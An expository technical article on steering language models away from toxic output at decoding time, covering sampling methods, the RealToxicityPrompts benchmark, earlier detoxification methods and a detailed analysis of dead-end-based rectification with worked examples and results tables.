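# Steering language models away from toxic text during decoding: dead-end analysis and KL-regularised control

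## How a language model picks tokens and how toxic text is scored

A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Decoding-time steering methods control what the model writes by altering these probabilities, or by choosing among texts drawn from them, without changing the model's weights. The unchanged model is called the base model.

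Steering is commonly used for detoxification, which means keeping insults, slurs and threats out of the output. Language models learn from text that people have posted on the web, and some of it is toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, were toxic. Retraining a model on cleaner text takes computing power and requires access to the weights, whereas steering needs only the probabilities. Two steering methods have a worked-out theory. Rectification caps a token's probability according to the estimated chance that the text will end up toxic. Controlled decoding raises or lowers each token's probability according to the expected reward of the finished text, with a penalty for straying from the base model.

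### From probabilities to text

Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The prefix $s$ is the prompt plus whatever the model has already added. The base model gives a candidate next token $a$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities, one for each token.

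The model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that every token, however absurd, therefore gets some probability, because an exponential is never zero. This means that slurs also have at least a little probability in every context.

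A decoding method then uses the probabilities to choose the text. Always choosing the most probable text works badly in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 with beam search, which tracks several high-probability continuations and returns the best one, and the model got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability produces incoherent text instead. The researchers attributed this to the "unreliable tail", thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. If that share is 5% at every step, a 20-token continuation has a 64% chance of containing at least one token from the tail.

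The usual fix is to exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, often 0.9. The size of this set depends on the context, so it may hold one token when a continuation is nearly certain and hundreds when many nouns would fit. A fixed $k$ cannot adapt, so a small $k$ makes text bland where many continuations would fit, and a large $k$ allows nonsense where few would. Another option is to divide the logits by a temperature before the exponential. A temperature below one shifts probability toward the most probable tokens without removing any.

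For some years, it was unclear why discarding low-probability tokens works so well. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has nonzero probability in the true distribution of language. This guarantees plausibility, which has little to do with whether the text is toxic. After a hostile prompt, a curse may be the most plausible next word, and top-p sampling will keep it.

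### Generation as a decision process

Steering methods are usually described in terms from reinforcement learning, the study of choosing actions to collect reward. The prefix is the state and the next token is the action. Each action has a fully predictable effect, since the new state is the old prefix with that token added to the end. Generation stops when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

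*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives every unfinished prefix a reward of zero and the finished response whatever score a reward model assigns it. The reward model might be a toxicity classifier, or a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Scoring only the finished response is sensible for toxicity, because half a sentence is often too little to judge. It also creates the central difficulty, which is that the language model has to choose each token before the response is scored.

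A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability for a given prefix. The base model is one policy, and a steering method builds another from it. A value function bridges the gap between choice and verdict. For any prefix it gives the reward that the finished response will receive on average:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\text{finished response}) \mid s \,\right]$$

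where the average runs over the ways in which some policy, usually the base model, might complete the text. The value of a prefix is therefore the average of the values one token later, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens.

The prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose only three tokens can come next, "her" with probability 0.5, "his" with 0.3 and "the" with 0.2. A toxic response has a reward of −1 and any other response has a reward of 0. If the base model goes on to write something toxic 40% of the time after "her" and 5% of the time after either alternative, the values after these tokens are −0.40, −0.05 and −0.05. The value of the prompt is then −0.225, which corresponds to a 22.5% chance of a toxic response.

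Making "her" less probable lowers that chance. It also pulls the output away from what the base model would have written, and the standard measure of the pull is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the steered policy gives "her" 0.1 and divides the rest between "his" and "the" in their old proportions, so that they get 0.54 and 0.36. Then

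$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.54 \ln\frac{0.54}{0.3} + 0.36 \ln\frac{0.36}{0.2} = -0.161 + 0.317 + 0.212 = 0.368$$

The same sum for other settings gives this:

| Probability of "her" | Chance of a toxic ending | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (base model) | 22.5% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.69 |

Lowering the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 removes 3.5 percentage points of toxicity, as does lowering it from 0.1 to 0. The first step adds 0.02 to the KL divergence and the second adds 0.33, about sixteen times as much. A method that penalises divergence will therefore reduce a common token's probability more readily than it will eliminate the token. Removing a rare token with a base probability of 1% adds only 0.01, so banning slurs adds almost no divergence in most contexts.

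The order of the two policies matters because, with the base model first, banning a token would make the divergence infinite. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the tokenwise divergences, averaged over the prefixes that the steered policy reaches. Mudgal and colleagues penalise this divergence because they expect a policy that drifts far from the base model to get worse at everything the reward does not measure.

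Perplexity approaches text quality from another side. It measures how improbable a model finds a given text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(y_t \mid \text{everything before } y_t)\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the text's $n$ tokens. If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their perplexity is 4, the same as if it chose evenly among four options each time.

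Papers on detoxification use "perplexity" for two measurements that are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues ran their steered models over a fixed set of human-written web pages, which tests whether steering has made the models worse at predicting ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to score the steered output. This tests whether the output reads like probable English.

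Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but only up to a point. The looping text from beam search has very low perplexity, and Holtzman and colleagues argued that good output should match the perplexity of human writing, not fall below it. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model's training data. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) used an early OpenAI model to score the closing lines of Shakespeare's sonnets, which averaged 334, compared with 44 for lines generated by GPT-2.

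### The benchmark and its scores

Most work on detoxification during decoding reports results on RealToxicityPrompts, the data set from Gehman and colleagues' paper of that name. They took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one for toxicity. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. A model has to continue it, usually for up to 20 tokens.

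The set contains 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, so about 22% are toxic. This share is deliberately much higher than a random sample of the web would contain, since only around 2% of the documents in the source collection counted as toxic.

The scores come from the Perspective API, an automated service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Under Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, lack of respect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. The API gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which Gehman and colleagues treat as the probability that the text is toxic, using 0.5 as the threshold. The service wrongly flags some harmless text, such as plain mentions of minority identities. It will shut down at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

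The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and two metrics summarise their toxicity scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones, with toxicity probabilities of 88% and 48%. The results for GPT-3, a much larger model, were almost the same. They used top-p sampling at 0.9 throughout, so both models produced toxic text even with the tail of unlikely tokens cut off.

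Both metrics describe the worst of 25 continuations, not the rate at which a user would meet toxic text. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce the 48%. Real prompts differ in risk, so the true average is somewhat higher, but it can still be far below 48%. The worst case is arguably the right thing to track for a system that answers millions of people.

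The challenging subset consists of 1,225 prompts on which each of the five unmodified models in the study, including GPT-3, produced at least one continuation scoring about 0.9 or above. Many of these prompts are themselves toxic. Others look innocent and tend to stop just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase such as "full of".

### Earlier ways of steering, and what they missed

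The crudest method, a word filter, sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero and rescales the rest. Another method rejects toxic samples after they are finished. The system writes a continuation, scores it with a toxicity classifier, and tries again if the score is too high. After a fixed number of failures, four in one common version, it returns the least toxic attempt.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which uses the gradient of a small classifier to shift the model's internal activations toward the desired attribute before each token. It includes a KL term to keep the text fluent. Gehman and colleagues found PPLM much slower than plain GPT-2, at 14 seconds per continuation compared with 0.2 seconds.

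Self-debiasing uses the base model itself to find which tokens to suppress. It puts an instruction such as "the following text contains sexually explicit language" before the prompt, checks which tokens become more probable as a result, and scales down those tokens' probabilities when generating the real continuation.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a smaller language model that can write in either a desired or an undesired mode. It applies Bayes' rule to the probabilities from the two modes to calculate how likely the text up to and including each candidate token is to belong to the desired class. It does this for all candidate tokens at once, and ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM on the same base model.

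DExperts also works by contrast, with one small model trained on toxic comments (the anti-expert, $P^-$) and another on non-toxic comments (the expert, $P^+$):

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{P^{+}(a \mid s)}{P^{-}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength, and Liu and colleagues chose 2. If the anti-expert assigns a token twice the probability that the expert does, this divides the token's weight by four before rescaling.

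FUDGE, from Yang and Klein, multiplies each token's base probability by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed text will have the desired attribute. The classifier takes only the prefix and the candidate token as input, but it is trained on prefixes labelled by whether the full text has the attribute.

On GPT-2, the word filter lowered the probability of toxicity only from 88% to 81% for toxic prompts, and from 48% to 43% for the others. Plenty of toxic text contains no word from any blocklist. The filter also acts too late. In the example above, "her" is a harmless token that no sensible blocklist would include, yet choosing it can lead to a sentence about violence against a woman. By the time a forbidden word comes up, the sentence may already be about that violence, and the next most probable word may be hardly better. Rejection catches the toxic ending, but only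 after the model has generated the whole text, and it doesn't identify which token led there. If nine in ten continuations are toxic, four attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time.

The other methods fall in between. Yang and Klein criticise PPLM for optimising greedily for the next extension of the text. GeDi classifies the text up to and including the candidate token. DExperts takes some indirect account of what may follow. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the anti-expert gives "her" more weight than "his" because a model trained on toxic comments has learned how such sentences tend to begin. But the ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities reflects how typical a token is of toxic comments, not how often this base model would go on to write something toxic from this prefix.

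FUDGE comes closest to addressing that question, and the gap does not apply to it in the same way. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the model had to end a couplet with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would already have made sense, but the model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Yang and Klein tested the method on couplets, topics and the formality of translations, but not on toxicity. They also concede that the method cannot guarantee the desired attribute because the classifier makes errors.

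## Capping tokens that lead to toxic endings: dead-end analysis

FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of how likely the text is to end well. Rectification uses a similar estimate to cap each token's probability. If a token would lead to a toxic text 80% of the time, the model may choose it at most 20% of the time. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, proved that such a cap enforces a precise safety condition. They also trained a small network to estimate the cap and used it to make much larger models less toxic. The theory comes from Fatemi's earlier work on dead ends, which are situations where a bad outcome has become unavoidable but has not yet happened.

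### Dead-ends in games and hospitals

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead-end as a state from which every course of action reaches an undesired ending with probability one, after some finite number of steps. A program that learns by trial and error can waste much of its training in dead-ends. It gets a signal when it reaches the ending but none when it enters the dead-end, which can happen much earlier. The researchers limited how often the program tries an action, according to the chance that the action leads into a dead-end. Their tests included the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

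*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) then applied the idea to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors can't experiment freely on patients, and hospital records seldom contain enough variety to show which treatment is best. But the records may still show which treatments tend to end in death, so learning what to avoid is a more realistic goal.

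The paper illustrates dead-ends with a small grid world. In one region, each step has a 70% chance of moving the agent right and otherwise leaves it in place, whatever the agent tries to do. The agent dies when it reaches a gate to the right. It may spend a while in this region, but it can't avoid the gate.

The rule for avoiding such regions is the security condition. Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a dead-end, and $F_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads straight to a bad ending. For any level $p$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the p in top-p sampling), a secure policy must satisfy

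$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge p \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - p$$

A treatment that leads to a dead-end or to death 80% of the time should therefore be chosen no more than 20% of the time in that state.

Nobody has a list of the dead-ends, so nobody can calculate these probabilities directly. Fatemi and colleagues get around this with a special reward, which is −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else. The optimal value function $Q^*_D(s,a)$ is the expected reward after action $a$ if every later choice is the best possible. Because the only reward is −1 for a bad ending, $-Q^*_D$ is the lowest probability of a bad ending that anyone could achieve after this action. It has three parts:

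$$-Q^*_D = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

The term $M_D$ covers bad endings that follow from states that are not dead-ends, even though every later choice is optimal. It cannot be negative, so $P_D + F_D$ is at most $-Q^*_D$. If $P_D + F_D$ is at least $p$, then $1 + Q^*_D$ is at most $1-p$. A policy that keeps $\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q^*_D(s,a)$ therefore meets the security condition at every level $p$, without anyone having to find the dead-ends first.

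The researchers tried this on the records of 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died, with 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses as the possible actions. Their networks classified more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before a patient's death as detrimental, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They did not validate the results on data from another hospital. They listed automated dialogue among the other fields where the method might work.

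### From certain death to probable toxicity

Toxicity is less clear-cut than death. The same words can be banter between friends and abuse from a stranger. A language model also picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prefix may end well or badly. Cao and colleagues therefore replace certainty with a probability β. A β-dead-end is a prefix from which a toxic ending follows with probability at least β within a limited number of tokens. Setting β to 1 gives the original dead-end. The security condition becomes

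$$P^{\beta}_D(s,a) + F^{\beta}_D(s,a) \ge p \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - \beta p$$

Here $P^{\beta}_D$ is the probability that token $a$ leads to a β-dead-end, and $F^{\beta}_D$ is the probability that the text ends with this token and counts as toxic with probability above β. For example, if a token leads to a 0.9-dead-end half the time, its cap is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

"Half the time" makes sense only if something other than the model influences what comes next, such as a second speaker in a dialogue. When the model continues a text alone, choosing a token always produces the same new prefix, which either is a β-dead-end or isn't. The level $p$ is then 1 or 0, and the rule reduces to a cap of $1-\beta$ on tokens that create a β-dead-end and no cap on the others.

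Theorem 1 in the paper uses the same reward as the medical work, −1 for a toxic ending and 0 otherwise, with no discount for later endings. Under this theorem, any policy with $\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q^*_D(s,a)$ meets the new condition for every $p$ and β.

The argument runs as it did for the sepsis patients. Each path into a β-dead-end adds at least β times its own probability to the chance of a toxic ending, and so does an immediate ending that counts as toxic with a probability above β. Every other path adds zero or more. If the left side of the condition is at least $p$, then

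$$-Q^*_D(s,a) \;\ge\; \beta\left(P^{\beta}_D(s,a) + F^{\beta}_D(s,a)\right) \;\ge\; \beta p$$

which means that $1 + Q^*_D$ is at most $1 - \beta p$. A policy below the former is also below the latter.

One cap works for every β because the levels are nested. If a prefix leads to a toxic ending at least 80% of the time, it is a β-dead-end for every β up to 0.8. The strictest of the resulting caps is 0.2, which is $1 + Q^*_D$, so the user never has to choose a value for β.

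Theorem 1 requires the exact optimal values, which no network will learn for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Theorem 2 allows an approximation $Q_D$ in their place if it meets three conditions:

- $Q_D$ is −β or lower at every β-dead-end.
- $Q_D(s,a)$ is never higher than the expected reward for the step plus the best value that $Q_D$ gives one step later.
- $Q_D$ is never positive.

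The proof needs only one step of lookahead. A token's risk, $-Q_D$, is at least as high as the risk of the state it leads to, assuming the best choice there. That risk is at least β for a β-dead-end and at least zero for any other state, because no value is positive. This again gives $-Q_D \ge \beta p$. Estimates for safe prefixes can be quite inaccurate without affecting the result. Fatemi and colleagues had already noted in the appendix to the medical paper that if the estimates for dead-ends don't reach −1, the guarantee weakens gradually instead of failing.

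The theorem is useful mainly because the true value function of any policy, which Cao and colleagues write as $Q^{\pi}_D$, meets all three conditions. The average value of the tokens that a policy might choose next can't exceed the value of the best one, and no policy can have a higher value than the optimal one at a dead-end. Developers can therefore base the cap on how often a particular model's continuations turn toxic. Because $Q^{\pi}_D$ is never higher than $Q^*_D$, the cap may be stricter than the theorem requires. Cao and colleagues accept this because users can adjust the strength of the method anyway.

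### Training the risk predictor

The reward comes from a toxicity classifier, which Cao and colleagues trained on a public collection of labelled comments. The classifier reached 96.1% accuracy on held-out comments. More than 96% of its scores were either above 0.9 or below 0.1, so they gave a reward of −1 to any text scoring above 0.5.

The predictor is GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Its training data started with 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments. Only 5.9% of these were toxic, so the researchers discarded 90% of the rest, which raised the toxic share to about 39%. They cut each remaining comment to its first 11 tokens and had the language model write ten continuations of up to 20 tokens. The classifier scored all ten, and the researchers kept only the most toxic and the least toxic. This produced 312,000 training texts.

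The predictor learns from pairs of neighbouring tokens in these texts. For a prefix $s$, its next token $a$, the new prefix $s'$ and the token $a'$ that follows, training reduces the square of

$$\delta = r + \text{clip}\left(Q_D(s',a'),\, -1,\, 0\right) - Q_D(s,a)$$

In a toxic continuation, the target for the last token is −1. The target for the token before it is the current estimate for the last token, and so on back to the prompt. After many rounds of training, the −1 has spread to the beginning of the continuation. Where toxic and harmless texts share the same opening, the estimate settles at minus the fraction that are toxic. Clipping keeps the targets between −1 and 0, so each can be read as minus a probability. As is common in such systems, a slower-changing copy of the network supplies the estimate for $a'$, which keeps the target from shifting with every update.

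This update rule is called SARSA, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action it uses. Q-learning, the usual way to estimate optimal values, would replace the observed token $a'$ with the token that has the highest estimated value. Cao and colleagues avoid this because the data contain almost none of the possible next tokens for any given prefix, so the values of tens of thousands of unseen tokens would be guesses. At least one guess would nearly always be close to zero, and taking the maximum would select it, making every prefix look safe.

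### Would the optimal value cap anything?

Better data would probably not make the maximum useful. Even with perfect estimates, the optimal value should be close to zero for almost any prefix, because there is nearly always a harmless way to finish the text. After "he grabbed her", the base model in the earlier example produces something toxic 40% of the time, but a writer avoiding toxicity could continue with "coat from the rack", so the optimal value would be 0 and the cap 1.

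*Systematic Rectification* contains an example of such a rescue. Given the prompt "I got pissed off and opened my window and", GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) writes a continuation in which the narrator yells an obscenity. The researchers then switched rectification on just before the swear word, after "yelled at him to get the", where only one word seemed to fit. The model wrote "[bleep] out" instead, and the toxicity score fell from 79.7% to 7.4%.

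Research on robots and other physical systems reaches a similar result more formally. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) proves that the optimal risk is zero in every state from which the agent can still avoid a dead-end.

The optimal ceiling would therefore act mainly on tokens that make a text toxic beyond repair, such as the last piece of a slur. In practice this would resemble a word filter, without the foresight that distinguishes rectification.

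The definition of a β-dead-end has a related ambiguity. The proof of Theorem 1 works only if the toxic ending has probability β even when every later token is the best one available. But Cao and colleagues include the randomness of sampling in β, which suggests that β describes what a model would ordinarily write. If so, a prefix can be a 0.8-dead-end and still have an optimal value of zero, so $1 + Q^*_D$ would allow any probability.

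SARSA avoids the problem because it estimates how often ordinary continuations turn toxic. If that happens 80% of the time, the cap is 0.2 by definition. This estimate, $Q^{\pi}_D$, is stricter than $Q^*_D$, and for language that strictness is probably the main reason the cap reduces toxicity. Cao and colleagues treat it as a side effect and present $Q^{\pi}_D$ as a workable substitute for $Q^*_D$.

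### What the choice of training texts does to the estimates

The predictor learns the risk in its training texts, and the researchers' selection of these texts probably distorts that risk. They kept only two of the ten continuations for each prompt, which changes the prompt's apparent risk. Discarding harmless comments doesn't have this effect, because it changes which prompts the predictor is trained on but not what the language model writes after them.

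Suppose a prompt leads to a toxic continuation with probability $q$. The most toxic of ten continuations is toxic unless all ten are harmless, and the least toxic one is toxic only if all ten are. The expected share of toxic texts among the two is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 - (1-q)^{10} + q^{10}\,\right]$$

| True risk after the prompt | Risk in the training texts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 33% |
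| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% |

The selection pulls most risks toward one half. A prompt with a true risk of 10% should have a cap of 0.9, but a predictor that fits the training texts perfectly would set it at 0.67. For a true risk of 90%, it would set the cap at 0.33 instead of 0.10. The order of the risks stays the same, so the predictor can still distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones. The same pull should affect prefixes later in the text, though its size there is harder to calculate.

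This choice helps because most prompts yield few toxic continuations, and a toxic and a harmless ending to the same prompt make an informative contrast. But it undermines the guarantee where it matters most. Theorem 2 requires a value of −0.9 or lower at a 0.9-dead-end, and a predictor trained this way might give −0.67. More generally, Fatemi and colleagues warned in the medical paper's appendix that the conditions may not hold for neural networks, particularly ones that are too optimistic about some actions. The theorems give a reason to use a ceiling of this form, but experiments are needed to show whether the trained system works.

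### Applying the cap

Suppose only three tokens can come next, A, B and C, with these invented numbers:

| Token | Base probability | Risk of a toxic ending | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Only A is above its cap. Cao and colleagues use the caps to truncate the language model's distribution, so A drops to 0.2 while B and C keep 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 0.6, but they must add up to 1 before the model can sample from them. The simplest fix is to divide each by 0.6, which gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, but this puts A back above its cap.

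Holding A at 0.2 and dividing the remaining 0.8 between B and C in their old proportions would give probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which keep every token within its cap. The chance of a toxic ending would be 22%, compared with 32% after plain rescaling and 51% for the base model. But no policy can satisfy the caps if they add up to less than 1 across all available tokens, as in a true dead-end, where every cap is zero.

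Cao and colleagues make the caps stricter with a threshold ε. They considered subtracting ε from each cap but settled on

$$\text{cap}_{\varepsilon}(s,a) = \frac{1 + Q_D(s,a) - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

Dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ leaves a cap of 1 unchanged, so the formula disturbs safe, probable tokens less than plain subtraction would. A token whose estimated risk is $1-\varepsilon$ or higher gets a probability of zero. With truncation and plain rescaling, the example comes out as follows:

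| Threshold ε | Cap on A | Final A, B and C | Chance of a toxic ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | – | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 51% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.22, 0.59, 0.20 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 7.5% |

At 0.3 the threshold removes A altogether, and no amount of rescaling can bring it back.

Without a threshold, the cap affects a token only if its probability and risk add up to more than 1. In the earlier example, "her" had a probability of 0.5 and a risk of 0.4, so its cap of 0.6 changes nothing. Even with ε at 0.3, the chance of a toxic ending only falls from 22.5% to about 21%. A slur with a probability of 1% and a risk of 95% also stays below its cap of 0.05, although a threshold of 0.1 would remove it. Rectification therefore sharply restricts the most dangerous tokens but barely affects those with moderate risk, whereas controlled decoding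 puts the same kind of prediction into an exponential weight, which shifts probability away from every risky token.

The caps also affect which sampling method is suitable. A top-p set may contain only a few near-synonyms, and if all of them are dangerous, the model has no harmless token to choose. Cao and colleagues therefore use top-k sampling, which always keeps the same number of candidates. They acknowledge that setting the threshold too high can still leave the model with no usable tokens.

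The method needs only the language model's token probabilities, so it also works on models available only through an API. One predictor can steer any model with the same vocabulary. The researchers steered GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, using a predictor about 1,500 times smaller that was trained on GPT-2 XL's continuations. OpenAI's API normally returned the probabilities of only five tokens per step, but by special arrangement the researchers received 100. They treated all other tokens as having zero probability.

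### Results on ordinary prompts

The main test used GPT-2 on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, plus 10,000 texts that the model wrote without a prompt. The percentages below are toxicity probabilities. The sample filter is the rejection method described earlier, set to accept scores up to 0.01.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.2% | 32.3% | 13.9% |
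| PPLM | 78.0% | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| Word filter | 76.8% | 27.0% | 4.2% |
| Self-debiasing, stronger setting | 58.7% | 11.5% | 5.7% |
| Further training on filtered text | 54.8% | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| Sample filter | 32.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4, with sample filter | 4.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

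The paper's headline result is a drop in toxicity probability from 83.2% to 18.5% on toxic prompts, a relative reduction of 78%. Cao and colleagues attribute it to GPT-2 XL in their introduction but to the smaller GPT-2 in the results. Expected maximum toxicity on the same prompts fell from 0.69 to 0.34. They list DExperts only for non-toxic prompts, where its toxicity probability was 11.8%, about twice that of rectification at the strictest threshold.

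These results are more impressive because the predictor learned from different prompts and a different toxicity classifier than the ones in the test. It could not adapt to the quirks of the Perspective API, whose reliability is open to doubt. However, plain GPT-2 used top-p sampling and the rectified model used top-k, so some of the difference may come from the sampling method.

The sample filter is simple but performs well against rectification. On toxic prompts, it beats rectification at a threshold of 0.3 and loses only to the strictest setting. On non-toxic prompts and without a prompt, it beats rectification at every threshold. Cao and colleagues claim that their method achieves the lowest toxicity on both toxic and non-toxic prompts, but on non-toxic prompts it does so only when they add the filter. They object that the filter may have to generate four continuations to deliver one,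 and often does on toxic prompts. Rectification also adds computation, since the predictor has to evaluate the candidate tokens at every step.

Combining the caps with the filter reduces toxicity far more than either does alone. The filter fails when nearly everything the model writes is toxic, and the caps make that less common. On toxic prompts, the combination cuts the toxicity probability to 4.6%, about a quarter of the probability with the caps alone and a seventh of that with the filter alone.

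The threshold strongly affects the results of this test. At 0.1, more than half of the toxic prompts still produce at least one toxic continuation. One likely reason is that 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens give a model as many as 500 chances to pick a rare but dangerous token, and weak caps don't limit rare tokens. The compressed risk estimates may add to the problem, because they make the most dangerous tokens look safer than they are.

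### Results on the hardest prompts

The second test used the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts and the larger models. Each model generated text by following the most probable tokens. GPT-2 XL used beam search, and GPT-3 used greedy decoding, a simpler version that tracks only one continuation. The percentages here are the share of continuations scored as toxic, so they are not comparable with the worst-of-25 figures above. The researchers measured perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

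| Method on GPT-2 XL | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Further training on filtered text | 51.5% | 18.8 |
| Self-debiasing, weaker setting | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, stronger setting | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Sample filter | 17.4% | – |
| Rectification, ε = 0 | 30.8% | 17.4 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 23.8% | 17.6 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.2 | 16.3% | 18.5 |
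| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 10.1% | 21.6 |

This table gives the best evidence for rectification. Without any threshold, rectification halves toxicity and leaves perplexity unchanged. Self-debiasing reaches a perplexity of 21.4 for about the same reduction. At a similar perplexity of 21.6, rectification leaves only a third as many toxic continuations. The last step, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, removes 6 percentage points of toxicity but adds 3.1 to perplexity, nearly three times the increase from all the earlier steps combined. The headline result for GPT-2 required an even stricter threshold of 0.4.

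The caps work well without a threshold here, probably because the models used beam search, which follows high-probability tokens, and those are the ones the caps can lower. Rescaling also matters less when a method always takes the most probable token, since the cap only has to bring the dangerous token's probability below that of a safer one.

GPT-3 improved even more, with its share of toxic continuations falling from 53.8% to 20.8% without a threshold, to 9.7% at a threshold of 0.2 and to 4.9% at 0.3. The sample filter reached 17.5%. Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 offers more varied tokens after a toxic prompt, which gives the method more alternatives. The result also shows that risk estimates learned from one model can be useful for another, at least when both learned from similar text. This matters in practice because generating training continuations with the largest model would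 be expensive.

Rectification was weakest against threats. On GPT-2 XL, rectification at 0.3 reduced the share of threatening continuations from 16.2% to 8.3%, while the sample filter reduced it to 7.1% and self-debiasing to 6.7%. Cao and colleagues suspect the classifier behind the reward, since only 0.3% of its training comments were threats. If the classifier doesn't label a threatening ending as toxic, the predictor can't learn to anticipate it.

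One of the researchers' examples is consistent with this. The prompt describes a taxi driver who drives away yelling, and GPT-2 XL continues with a death threat that has a toxicity score of 96.2%. With rectification from the start, the driver says he doesn't know what the other person is talking about, and the score is 2.6%. When the researchers let the model write "I'm going to kill" before switching on rectification, it added "something" and closed the quotation, but the continuation still scored 44.1%.

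Cao and colleagues also asked people to compare rectification at a threshold of 0.3 with the stronger setting of self-debiasing. For each of 150 challenging prompts, the raters saw one continuation from each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. They judged the rectified text less toxic in 26.6% of cases, more toxic in 15.3%, and tied in 58.0%. The two methods were almost exactly even on grammar and coherence.

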